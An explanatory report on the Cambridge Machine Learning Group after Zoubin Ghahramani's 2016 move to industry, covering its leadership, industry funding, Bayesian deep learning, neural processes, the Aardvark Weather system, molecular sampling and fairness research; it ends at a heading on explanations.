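# The Cambridge Machine Learning Group since Zoubin Ghahramani's move to industry in 2016

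## What was the group in 2016, and who has run it since?

The Machine Learning Group, in the University of Cambridge's Department of Engineering, studies how computers can learn from data. It became known for Bayesian methods, which use probability to represent uncertainty. The group is part of the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL), which also includes several computational neuroscience groups. CBL researchers use engineering methods to understand the brain and to build artificial learning systems.

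In 2016 the group's most prominent member was Zoubin Ghahramani, Professor of Information Engineering, who led about 30 researchers. That December Uber bought a start-up he had co-founded, and he has worked in industry ever since, first at Uber and then at Google. The senior figures in Cambridge since then have been Carl Edward Rasmussen, Richard Turner, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Adrian Weller, all of whom already worked there when Uber bought the start-up.

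### Bayesian inference and Gaussian processes

In the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *About Us*, the members name Bayesian modelling and inference as a particular strength. Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over possible models, or over the parameters θ of one model. This is the prior. When data D arrive, Bayes' rule reweights each candidate according to how probable it made those data:

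p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The result, p(θ|D), is the posterior. To predict an outcome y for a new input x, a Bayesian does not pick the best candidate and discard the rest. The prediction averages over all of them, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Suppose there are only two models, equally plausible at the start, and the data are 7/3 times as probable under the first as under the second. The posterior weights are then 0.7 and 0.3. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 under the first model and 0.2 under the second, the combined prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A forecaster who used only the more probable model would announce 0.9, which would hide the doubt about which model was right.

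The integral is a sum of two terms when there are two models, but with a neural network it runs over every possible setting of perhaps millions of parameters, and nobody can compute it exactly. Methods that estimate the posterior instead are called approximate inference. Variational methods choose a simpler family of distributions and adjust one member until it is as close to the posterior as possible. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw a long series of random samples whose distribution converges on the posterior. Variational methods are usually faster, but they can badly misjudge how spread out the posterior is. Sampling has better long-run guarantees, but for a large model it may take too much computation to get that far.

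A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The modeller chooses a covariance function k(x,x′), which sets how similar the function's values at two inputs should be. The values at any finite set of inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and if the measurement noise is also Gaussian, the posterior has an exact formula. In the simplest case, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and there is a single noise-free observation y at input x. The prediction at a new input x* then has mean k(x*,x)·y and variance 1 − k(x*,x)². If y = 2 and the new input is close enough that k = 0.9, the prediction is 1.8 with variance 0.19. Far away, where k = 0.1, it is 0.2 with variance 0.99, barely below the prior variance. Much of the method's appeal is that its predictions include this measure of uncertainty. However, the exact calculation for n observations takes time that grows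 as n³, so large datasets need approximations here too. Rasmussen wrote the field's standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), with Chris Williams.

### Ghahramani's career after 2016 and his tie to Cambridge

Ghahramani went to Uber when it acquired the start-up, Geometric Intelligence. In March 2017 Uber made him chief scientist, in charge of its AI Labs and of machine learning strategy across the business. He kept his chair, and the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering announced in *New role for Cambridge AI and machine learning expert* that he would be on leave. He moved to Google in 2020 and in 2021 became head of Google Brain, one of its two main AI research divisions. Google merged that division with DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, where he is a vice president of research.

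Ghahramani has kept the professorship. St John's College, Cambridge, confirmed both posts in *World leader in artificial intelligence elected as an Honorary Fellow*, when he gave up his academic fellowship there after 16 years. He had become a fellow in 2009, which dates the change to about 2025. But the Computational and Biological Learning Lab has told PhD applicants that he is on academic leave and not accepting new students. *PhD positions in Advanced Machine Learning at Cambridge*, an advert posted by Hernández-Lobato (2025), lists Ghahramani first among the group's researchers but not among the supervisors to whom a student can apply.

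His one large research commitment in Cambridge since 2016 is a Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* dates the award to October 2021. UKRI provided £2.6 million, the smallest of five awards it announced together, according to the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows*. The companies Graphcore, Invenia Labs, Tractable and Wayve together added £1.45 million. The programme was meant to make learning systems more robust, for example by having them report when they cannot reach a correct conclusion instead of continuing to a wrong one.

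The scheme's purpose was to keep or attract leading researchers in Britain, and Ghahramani was to hold the fellowship "jointly while continuing to work at Google", according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani*. Much of the work on site fell to a co-investigator, Ferenc Huszár, a former member of the group who now teaches in Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology. An early vacancy, ELLIS's *Research Associate/SRA in Deep Learning Theory*, with funds available from June 2022, was for a researcher in Huszár's department who would work primarily with him. In December 2024 the University of Cambridge (2024) advertised a post in Engineering, funded by the same fellowship, on cooperation between people and AI. Ghahramani's tie is therefore more than honorary, but it is to one programme and does not amount to running the group.

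### Rasmussen, Turner, Hernández-Lobato and Weller

Rasmussen comes closest to being Ghahramani's successor. He was a senior figure well before 2016. In 2014 he and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems launched a joint Cambridge–Tübingen doctoral programme, according to *Machine Learning*, their advert for its places (Rasmussen and Schölkopf, 2026). In about 2020 the Cambridge ELLIS unit, the local branch of a European network of machine learning centres, introduced him as head of both CBL and the Machine Learning Group. He was also the unit's director and chief scientist of the Cambridge company Prowler.io.

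It is less clear whether Rasmussen still holds both headships. In a profile that was online in December 2025, he described himself as head of CBL and as "a professor in" the Machine Learning Group. This is good evidence that he still headed CBL then, but it doesn't show whether he still headed the group. The group may have no formal head, since its professors each run their own team and CBL lists those teams separately.

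Turner was supervising doctoral students in Cambridge by 2013, judging by the start dates on his list of former students. He rose from reader to professor and used to direct the department's master's course in machine learning. He now divides his time between the group and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, where he leads research on weather prediction. In August 2026 he was leading a project in the department on forecasts for farmers in Ghana and Senegal, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate in Machine Learning (Fixed Term)* (2026).

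Hernández-Lobato was a postdoctoral researcher with Ghahramani from June 2011 to August 2014, then spent two years at Harvard. He returned to Cambridge as a university lecturer in September 2016, three months before Uber bought Geometric Intelligence. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he became an associate professor in 2021 and a professor in 2022, and was promoted again in 2025. Weller, who studies the trustworthiness of machine learning systems, was a principal research fellow by about 2020 and was also the Turing Institute's programme director for AI.

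The chronology rules out a replacement hire, but Ghahramani's departure may still have changed who did what. In 2017 Hernández-Lobato, still a new lecturer, was principal investigator on a large grant from Samsung, with Ghahramani, Rasmussen and Weller as co-investigators, though he might have led it even if Ghahramani had not left.

Rasmussen, Turner and Hernández-Lobato also took industry work, but unlike Ghahramani, they did not go on leave to do it. Rasmussen was involved with Prowler.io, Turner was a visiting researcher at Microsoft, and Hernández-Lobato has been chief AI officer of Angstrom AI since 2024.

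By November 2025 the group had about 40 researchers, and Hong Ge, Miri Zilka and Ayush Tewari had joined the list of supervisors. David Krueger, who worked on AI safety, had joined and left in the meantime. The rise from 30 to 40 is weak evidence of growth, because the earlier figure may have covered only the people who worked under Ghahramani.

### Who pays for the research

The largest awards since 2016 mix company money with grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI. The amounts below come from Hernández-Lobato, except the figure for the probabilistic AI hub, which comes from UKRI's *Machine Learning for Tomorrow*, the public record of the Microsoft partnership.

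| Years | Award | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Probabilistic machine learning for device data | Samsung Electronics | £1,366,528 |
| 2019–2024 | Machine Learning for Tomorrow | EPSRC and Microsoft Research | £3.7m (£2m and £1.7m) |
| 2020–2025 | Cambridge ELLIS unit | Eight companies and investment firms | €1m |
| 2020–2025 | Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship (Hernández-Lobato) | EPSRC | £1.3m |
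| 2024–2029 | AI Hub in Generative Models | EPSRC | £12m, of which £884,000 for Cambridge |
| 2024–2029 | ProbAI, a hub for probabilistic AI | EPSRC | £8,576,838 for the whole hub |

Both hubs are consortia of several institutions, so Cambridge's role is smaller than their overall size suggests. Its part of the generative models hub is about 7% of the total. That still pays for staff, and in June 2025 the group advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to work on the hub's programme. Turner leads Cambridge's part of ProbAI.

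Some of the eight companies behind the ELLIS unit had close ties to the group. Rasmussen was chief scientist of one, Prowler.io, and Christian Steinruecken, a member of the group, was co-founder and chief technology officer of another, Invenia Labs. Invenia later contributed to Ghahramani's fellowship too. These ties are not improper, and they may be hard to avoid in a small city, but they were closer than the term "industrial funding" suggests.

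The Microsoft partnership is the clearest example of what the money buys. The proposal provided for at least three doctoral students, one research associate and two senior research associates. Microsoft also contributed computing resources and a considerable amount of one employee's time to a joint paper, both of which a university would struggle to pay for. The partners helped to build ORBIT, an open collection of 4,733 phone videos in which 97 blind or partially sighted people recorded 588 objects. It is intended for training systems that learn to recognise a person's own belongings. The team reported to UKRI that its methods were being incorporated into Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for visually impaired users.

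One sponsor also led to others. Toyota, interested in self-driving cars that keep learning, gave £150,000 in 2020 and another £382,709 in 2023. Hawk-Eye, a sports technology company, sent an employee to work in the group for six months.

Industry funding mostly limits the group's choice of problem. Microsoft and the university chose health, enterprise tools and computer games as the partnership's test areas, and the proposal described the research as "central to realising Microsoft's vision". Smaller grants also matched the sponsor's business. Samsung paid for work on analysing device data, AstraZeneca on predicting the properties of molecules, and Intel on designing chips. These projects often used methods the group already favoured, which suggests that sponsors had less say over methods than over applications. The group seems to have remained free to publish, since the Microsoft team released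 its code and datasets. But the account of how well the partnership went comes from the grant recipients' own report to the body that funded them, and such reports rarely discuss projects that a sponsor turned down. The chip designer Arm gave money without conditions, but the sums were much smaller, with two gifts worth £75,000 in total.

Toyota later part-funded a permanent post in CBL, which the University of Cambridge advertised in July 2025 (*University Assistant Professor in Machine Learning*). The research area was broad, from probabilistic machine learning to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), but the university would "give priority to candidates" well placed to work with Toyota on its data and decision problems. This gives Toyota more influence than a three-year grant would, because the person appointed could stay for decades, though the advert did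 not oblige them to work on cars for that long. Rasmussen and Turner handled enquiries, another sign that they run the group.

The university had already advertised the post by February 2025, so either the first round failed to fill it or there was more than one vacancy. It planned to make its selection on 4 and 5 November but does not appear to have announced whom it chose. Tewari was on the list of PhD supervisors twelve days later, but there is no evidence connecting him with the Toyota money, and he may have been hired in the earlier round or by another route.

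### Where former members went

The Cambridge Machine Learning Group lists 109 former members with their current jobs. Universities employ 42 of them, and three more work at the research institutes Mila, Max Planck and INRIA. Google DeepMind employs 17, Microsoft five and OpenAI two. None is listed at Uber, so any colleagues who followed Ghahramani there in 2016 have since left or were never on the list.

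The list has no dates and includes people who left long before 2016, and DeepMind was recruiting machine learning researchers in London years before Ghahramani joined its parent company. The 17 therefore can't be attributed to his later move to Google.

The list also leaves out several recent graduates and is out of date in places. It places Felipe Tobar at the University of Chile, while Turner, who supervised him, lists him at Imperial College London. Turner's own list, which includes dates, shows a rather different pattern in the last few years. Six of his doctoral students finished in 2024 or 2025. Three went to trading firms (Citadel, Jump Trading and G-Research), one to Google DeepMind, one to the European weather forecasting centre and one to a company called Tandem. None went straight to a university post, whereas three of the seven who finished in 2022 and 2023 did. These are small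 numbers from one supervisor, and first jobs are a poor guide to careers. Yingzhen Li, for example, left for Microsoft Research in 2018 and now teaches at Imperial.

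## How did its probabilistic research take in deep learning?

The group was working on deep learning before Ghahramani left. In June 2015, he and his doctoral student Yarin Gal proposed a way to get uncertainty estimates from an ordinary neural network that needed little extra computation. They presented it at a major conference in 2016, months before Uber bought his start-up. Turner and his students later showed where such estimates fail, and used a different approach, invented at DeepMind, to build a weather forecasting system.

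### Dropout and Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of a fixed value for each. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that many engineers were already approximating such a network, without knowing it, by using dropout. This training technique switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step to keep it from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally switch all the units back on to make predictions. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model made of Gaussian processes stacked in layers.

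They advised leaving dropout on and running the same input through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread measures the uncertainty. If three runs gave 2, 3 and 4, the prediction would be 3 with a variance of 2/3, plus a constant for measurement noise. One test used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii. Far from the data, a standard dropout network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. Repeated runs also gave an absurd prediction, but the spread of their outputs showed that it was very uncertain.

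In 2015, Hernández-Lobato, then at Harvard, published a rival method with Ryan Adams, and Gal and Ghahramani compared their own method with it in their experiments.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a paper that Turner co-wrote, found a serious flaw in dropout and in the other popular approximation, mean-field inference, which treats every weight as an independent Gaussian variable. Suppose a network has seen two clusters of data with a wide gap between them. It should be less certain in the gap. But for networks with one hidden layer, they proved that neither approximation can be much less certain there. Take two points p and q on opposite sides of the origin, and a point r between them that is closer to the origin than either. If the line from p to q passes through the origin, mean-field inference always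 gives

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it can't exceed 0.02 at r, however wide the gap. With dropout it can't exceed 0.01. This is because the weights are independent, so each unit adds to the total variance and no correlations between weights can cancel any of it. Near-exact inference on the same network did show more uncertainty in the gap, so the approximation was at fault rather than the model.

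The flaw matters when a program uses its own uncertainty to decide which data to collect. Foong and colleagues started each method with five random points from a dataset on naval propulsion, then used it to pick 50 more, each time taking the point with the most uncertain prediction. The table shows the test errors; always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The Gaussian process gives the exact Bayesian answer for an infinitely wide network.

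| Method | One hidden layer: own choice | One hidden layer: random choice | Four hidden layers: own choice | Four hidden layers: random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, both approximations did far worse than picking points at random. Mean-field inference never sampled the clusters in the middle of the data. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had already seen the approximations fail on it, so the table shows how bad the problem can be but not how common it is.

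The main objection came from Gal's new group at Oxford, where Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argued in *Liberty or Depth* that the problem fades in deep networks. Layers multiply weights together, and products can be correlated even when the weights are not. If a, b and c are independent, ab and ac are still correlated because both contain a (provided neither b nor c averages zero). In deep image classifiers, Farquhar and colleagues found no significant difference between an approximation with independent weights and one that modelled correlations. Users may therefore be able to avoid the more complex methods, which take over twice as long to train.

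The two sides' theorems are compatible. Foong and colleagues themselves proved that a network with two hidden layers can represent any pattern of uncertainty under either approximation, but they object that training does not find it. In their experiments, deeper networks were still often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap, and when they started a network from a good solution, further training moved it away from that solution. Farquhar's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), reports that deeper mean-field networks can show some extra uncertainty in gaps, though not necessarily as much as near-exact sampling does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks matter. The Oxford group has the better case for image classification. Foong's warning applies to the problems the Cambridge group often works on, which have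 few input dimensions and real gaps in the data, such as those involving weather stations scattered over a map.

### Neural processes

A neural process avoids the posterior over weights altogether. Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, introduced the idea at DeepMind. They trained a network on many small datasets so that, given a new one, it could predict the missing values at once. The network makes a prediction in three steps:

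1. An encoder h turns each observed pair into a list of numbers, rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. The network averages these lists: r = (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n.
3. A decoder g takes the average and a new input x*, and outputs a mean and a variance: (μ, σ²) = g(x*, r).

If the encoder turns three observations into (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), their average is (1, 1) in any order. In training, the network is given part of a dataset and has to predict the rest, and it scores well only if its variances are realistic. The training datasets take the place of a prior, so nobody has to specify a covariance function. For n observations and m predictions, the method's computation grows as n + m, while that of an exact Gaussian process grows as (n + m)³. With 1,000 of each, those expressions equal 2,000 and 8 billion, though they leave out the amount of computation in each step.

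Turner's students soon improved the design. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (Gordon, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2019) built in translation equivariance, which means that if all the data shift in time or space, the predictions shift with them. The original design had to learn this from examples. In the new one, each observation adds a smooth bump to a map at its own location, and a second map records where there are data, which distinguishes a measured zero from a missing value. The model samples both maps on a regular grid, runs a convolutional network (the standard kind for images) over them, and converts the result into predictions at any location.

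On a sawtooth-shaped test function, the convolutional version achieved a log-likelihood of 1.43, against −0.16 for the two older designs. Log-likelihood is higher when a model gives more probability to what happened. The new network had 6,537 parameters, while the older ones had 66,818 and 149,250. Gordon and colleagues also compared it with the Gaussian processes from the winning entry in a competition on the changing brightness of simulated stars and other objects. The squared errors were similar (0.040 for the neural process and 0.037 for the Gaussian processes), but the neural process had a much better log-likelihood, 1.31 against −0.335, which means its uncertainty was far more realistic.

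The basic design loses two useful properties of Gaussian processes. First, it predicts each new point separately, so it can give the chance of a hot Monday and the chance of a hot Tuesday, but not the chance that both will be hot, because it doesn't model the correlation between them. Turner's group later developed versions that model these correlations. Second, the basic design doesn't use Bayes' rule to update its predictions when an observation is added. The network computes a new average instead, and the resulting predictions may not be consistent with any single prior.

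Young (2026) tried to measure this second loss in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*. Young works in Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, outside the group. With the model's constants set to 1, the gap for n observations is at most 2/(n+1)², which is 0.08 for four observations and about 0.0002 for 100. This suggests that the inconsistency matters mainly with fewer than about ten observations, a range in which people often use these models. But as Young acknowledges, the measure counts any change in one prediction after an observation elsewhere, including the changes that make the model useful. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the model is close to the right Bayesian answer.

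By 2024 the researchers were combining neural processes with transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *Translation Equivariant Transformer Neural Processes* (2024) kept the symmetry of the convolutional design. *Gridded Transformer Neural Processes for Large Unstructured Spatio-Temporal Data* (2024), which Weller and Turner co-wrote, moved scattered measurements onto a grid so that the method could handle much larger datasets.

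### Aardvark Weather

*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, the largest application so far. Turner led the work, and the first author, Anna Allen, was in the computer science department.

Conventional forecasting has three main stages. A weather centre combines new observations with its previous forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, simulates the physics forward on a supercomputer, and then adjusts the output for particular places. Earlier AI systems mostly replaced the simulation. Aardvark replaces all three stages with neural networks:

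- The encoder takes in readings from satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons. It uses the bump-and-grid method of Gordon and colleagues for scattered instruments, and a transformer then estimates 24 variables, such as wind and temperature, on a global grid.
- The processor is a chain of ten transformers, each of which moves the forecast forward by one day.
- The decoder converts the grid into forecasts of temperature and wind speed at individual stations.

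Good observational records are short, so the team first trained Aardvark on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 goes back to 1940, but the team used only the years from 1979, when satellite observations became widely available. ERA5 comes from a physics-based model, so Aardvark relied on conventional forecasting for its training, although it needs no conventional forecast when it runs.

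The team tested it on weather from 2018. Its global forecasts matched or beat those of the American GFS system at most lead times for nearly all the main variables, and for most of these variables they came close to those of HRES, ECMWF's more accurate system. It was weakest at short lead times and high altitudes. Its maps became blurred at longer lead times, which is common when a network is trained to minimise average error, because vague forecasts avoid large errors.

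Station forecasts were useful up to ten days ahead. The team compared them with HRES forecasts corrected for their usual errors at each station. In the United States, the team also compared them with the National Weather Service's forecasts, which draw on more than 30 models and human judgement.

| Region | Temperature | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Competitive with HRES, level with the National Weather Service | Worse than HRES, much better than the National Weather Service |
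| Europe | Competitive with HRES | Similar to HRES for four days, then better |
| West Africa | Better than HRES at all lead times | Generally better than HRES |
| Pacific | Better than HRES at all lead times | Slightly worse than HRES |

Because the system is one network, the team could also tune every stage at once for a single purpose. This cut one-day temperature errors by 6% in Europe, West Africa and the Pacific and by 3% in the United States.

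Aardvark used about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. It makes a forecast in about one second on four Nvidia A100 chips, while HRES needs about 1,000 node hours on a supercomputer. Some of that difference is due to HRES's grid, which is 15 times finer in each direction and has about 225 times as many points at each level. Turner said in the University of Cambridge's *Fully AI driven weather prediction system could start revolution in forecasting* that the team built Aardvark "on a desktop computer". The team trained it on data-centre chips, which took about 100 GPU hours, though a desktop may well be able to run it in minutes.

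Allen and colleagues list other limits of Aardvark Weather. It can't yet use new instruments that have no past data to train on, and it needs regular retraining as existing instruments drift. It also produces a single forecast rather than a range of possible ones. This last limit is surprising because the system is the group's best-known use of neural processes, which can estimate uncertainty as well as handle scattered data. Turner (2026), in *Aardvark weather*, still calls it a neural process. It can handle scattered data, but the team trained it to minimise error and it outputs no variances.

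### Project Cumulus and Aurora

The good results in West Africa led to Project Cumulus, the forecasting work for farmers in Ghana and Senegal. The University of Leeds announced the project in January 2026 in *Using AI for weather prediction in West Africa*. The Gates Foundation and the British government fund it, and the Alan Turing Institute leads it. The partners are the universities of Cambridge and Leeds, along with a university and the national weather agency in each African country.

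Farmers there mostly need to know about rain, and Aardvark did not forecast rain. The project also aims to forecast two to six weeks ahead, according to the University of Leeds, well beyond Aardvark's ten days and the roughly 15 days for which the details of the weather are predictable even in theory. Forecasts that far ahead can only estimate how the odds differ from normal, so the results from 2018 are little guide to whether Cumulus will succeed. At a meeting in Accra in April 2026, Turner said the team wants to better predict the start of the rainy season, among other things (Ghana Meteorological Agency, *GMet Hosts High-Level Scientific Meeting to Advance AI-Driven Weather Forecasting in Ghana*, 2026).

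Later in the project, Ghanaian and Senegalese researchers spent four weeks in Leeds working on detailed rainfall models. The University of Leeds' *West African partners visit Leeds for key collaboration* gives March 2027 as the end of the current phase. The team hopes to have moved from development to deployment by then. One test of success is whether the African partners own and run the system themselves. The announcements so far describe plans and give no accuracy figures.

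A shortage of local measurements could hold the project back. When Allen and colleagues removed all stations, ships and balloons from Aardvark's inputs, its error in estimating current surface temperature rose by only 8%, against 76% when they removed the satellites. This is encouraging for countries with few stations, but the 8% is a global average, and local forecasts still need local readings for training and checking. In November 2026 the head of SIGA, which oversees Ghana's state-owned bodies, warned that AI cannot make up for missing observations, according to The New Statesman's *Ghana must improve meteorological infrastructure to utilize AI* (2026). The country's weather agency also had a negative operating cash flow of 3.87 million cedis, so it may struggle to pay for more stations.

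Cumulus also draws on Aurora, a Microsoft model that Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues described in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2025). Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on over a million hours of weather and climate data, then adapted it to separate tasks, including air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. Unlike Aardvark, it starts from a conventional estimate of the current weather. Aurora is not the group's own model, but Turner co-wrote the paper and had been a visiting researcher in Microsoft's AI for science team, and Wessel Bruinsma is his former student.

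### Designing and sampling molecules

Hernández-Lobato has applied deep learning mainly to chemistry, and he directs an ELLIS research programme on molecule discovery. This work also began before Ghahramani left. Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues released *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* in October 2016. They trained a pair of networks, called an autoencoder, on about 250,000 drug-like molecules. One network turns a molecule's written formula into a list of numbers, and the other turns the numbers back into a formula. A chemist can change the numbers gradually to improve a predicted property, which is impossible with the formula itself. Many lists of numbers did not decode into a valid molecule, so Hernández-Lobato and Ryan-Rhys Griffiths later restricted the search to lists that were more likely to produce one.

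His more recent work is on how molecules move. A molecule constantly changes shape, and the probability of a shape x with energy E(x) at temperature T is proportional to exp(−E(x)/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. A shape with 2kT more energy than another is about 0.14 times as likely. Computing the energy of one shape is fairly easy, but sampling shapes with the right frequencies is hard, because a simulation can stay stuck near one shape for a very long time.

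In *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap* (2022), Midgley, Stimper, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues trained a generative model to propose molecular shapes directly. They tested it on alanine dipeptide, which has only 22 atoms, far fewer than a protein. The model learned from the energy formula alone, without simulated examples, and did better than a similar model trained on simulations while using a hundredth as many energy calculations. After the team reweighted the samples to correct the remaining errors, the distribution of the molecule's main angles was almost identical to the true one.

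Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a sample in many small steps. *No Trick, No Treat* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025), again with Hernández-Lobato as a co-author, assessed these and related samplers. Nearly all the successful ones relied on a built-in term that pushes samples towards lower energy. Without it, most failed to cover even a simple test distribution. The paper recommended comparing new samplers with the strong alternative of running an established Markov chain Monte Carlo method first and then training a generative model on its output. For this problem, deep learning has not made the older sampling methods obsolete.

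### Attention and language models

Weller and the doctoral student Valerii Likhosherstov worked with Google researchers on how much computation transformers need. A transformer processes a text of L tokens (words or parts of words) by comparing every token with every other, an operation called attention. This takes L² comparisons. Each comparison computes exp(q·k), where q and k are lists of numbers representing the two tokens.

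Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, replaced this with an approximation from kernel methods, the family to which Gaussian processes belong. If w is a random list of numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, then

exp(q·k) = average over w of [exp(w·q − |q|²/2) × exp(w·k − |k|²/2)]

The first factor depends only on q and the second only on k. A computer can therefore draw m random lists, add up the second factors for all the tokens once, and reuse the totals for every q. The number of terms then grows with L × m, so 10,000 tokens with m = 256 need 2.56 million terms instead of 100 million. Both factors are always positive, so the calculation avoids the negative weights that could make earlier random approximations unstable. The method introduces some random error, which shrinks as m grows. It contributes to deep learning in general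 and has little to do with uncertainty.

The probabilistic work used language models more directly in 2024, when James Requeima, a former student of Turner's who had moved to Toronto, worked with Turner and others on *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024). *LLM Processes* writes the observed data into a prompt as plain numbers, adds a new input, and reads off the probabilities that the language model gives to each possible next digit. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a first digit of 2, and then 0.5 to a 5 after the decimal point, the probability of a value between 2.5 and 2.6 is 0.3. This gives a full distribution without any further training.

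The user can also describe the data in words, for example as winter temperatures in Montreal, and the predictions change to fit. A Gaussian process has no simple way to use such a description. Predicting several points in turn also produces correlations between them, which the basic neural process lacks. But a language model needs far more computation for each prediction, and its answer can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the data. In 2025 Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues, including Turner, extended the method in *JoLT* to tables that mix numbers and categories. *JoLT* did better than competing methods when there were only a few example rows, and it could use a written description to help fill in missing entries.

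## What has the group done on trustworthy machine learning?

Trustworthy machine learning is research on whether people have good reason to rely on a learned system. It covers fairness, explanation, robustness, privacy and reliable uncertainty. Much of the group's work on it involves Adrian Weller, who explained the aim in his *Elson Ethics Lecture* (2018). He argued that people make themselves vulnerable when they trust something, so they need reliable measures of whether a system deserves their trust. In one of his examples, an image classifier labelled a picture as a panda with 58% confidence. After researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

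### Weller's posts and the route to policy

Weller worked in finance until 2004 and then took a doctorate in computer science. DeepAI's *Adrian Weller* dates his Cambridge research fellowship to 2015. He then worked outside the department at two new institutions, the Alan Turing Institute and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which studies AI's effects on society. He also advised the government through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI).

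| Institution | Weller's role | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | Research fellow, then director of research | Since 2015 |
| CFI | Research fellow, then also programme director for Trust and Society | Since 2016 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Fellow, now head of Safe and Ethical AI | Since 2016 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Programme director for AI | From 2018 until at least June 2022 |
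| CDEI | Member of the advisory board | Former role |

Weller's current titles come from an undated profile, University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller*, which lists the CDEI and programme director roles as past. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) still lists both as current on a page that mentions a paper due out in February 2024, but its biography of him is probably older than that. He was still running the Turing's AI programme in June 2022, according to a notice from a school where he was a governor, NLCS's *Governor Adrian Weller receives MBE* (2022). He listed his Cambridge, CFI and Turing affiliations on a paper in May 2025. That is the latest dated evidence, but he probably still holds those three posts in late 2026.

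Weller has also served on a UNESCO expert group on the ethics of AI. Such posts gave him access to policymakers, but they aren't evidence that any government adopted a particular finding from his research.

### Two ideas of fairness

Early research on fair machine learning mostly defined fairness as parity. Treatment parity means that a system ignores which group a person belongs to. Impact parity means that every group gets good outcomes at the same rate. If B₁(θ) is the share of group 1 that gets a good outcome, such as a loan, under the decision rule θ, then impact parity requires

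B₁(θ) = B₂(θ)

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, proposed two looser conditions, which they adapted from economic theories of bargaining and of dividing goods without envy. Weller was the only author from Cambridge. Preferred impact compares a rule θ with a parity rule θ′ and requires that no group does worse:

B₁(θ) ≥ B₁(θ′) and B₂(θ) ≥ B₂(θ′)

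Preferred treatment allows a separate rule for each group, as long as neither group would get more good outcomes under the other's rule.

Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in group 1 and 45 in group 2 would repay a loan. A rule that approves exactly those people makes no mistakes, but it fails impact parity because it approves the two groups at different rates. A parity rule could approve 45 applicants who would repay from each group, but this would refuse 15 people in group 1 who would have repaid, with no gain for group 2. The accurate rule satisfies preferred impact relative to this parity rule because each group gets at least as many approvals.

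But the bank could also achieve parity by approving 50 people from each group. That rule also makes 15 mistakes (ten wrongful refusals and five bad loans), but it gives group 2 five more loans than the accurate rule does, so the accurate rule now fails preferred impact. Whether a rule satisfies preferred impact therefore depends on which parity rule it is compared with, and the definition doesn't specify which one to use.

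Zafar and colleagues tested the conditions on 20,000 artificial cases. With no fairness condition, the system was right 87% of the time. Parity reduced this to 57%, and preferred impact to 76%. Preferred treatment kept it at 87%, but gave good outcomes to 20% of one group and 84% of the other. The researchers designed the data so that the groups would fare differently, and parity may reduce accuracy less on other data. On three real datasets, about reoffending, incomes and police stops, each preference condition alone reduced accuracy less than parity did. Imposing both at once was slightly less accurate than parity on the income data.

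A group can also prefer a rule that some of its members would reject. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) called the group condition "fundamentally different" from ordinary envy-freeness, which concerns individuals. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that group and individual preferences can differ and that parity is sometimes the better goal.

### Who uses explanations, and whether they can be faked

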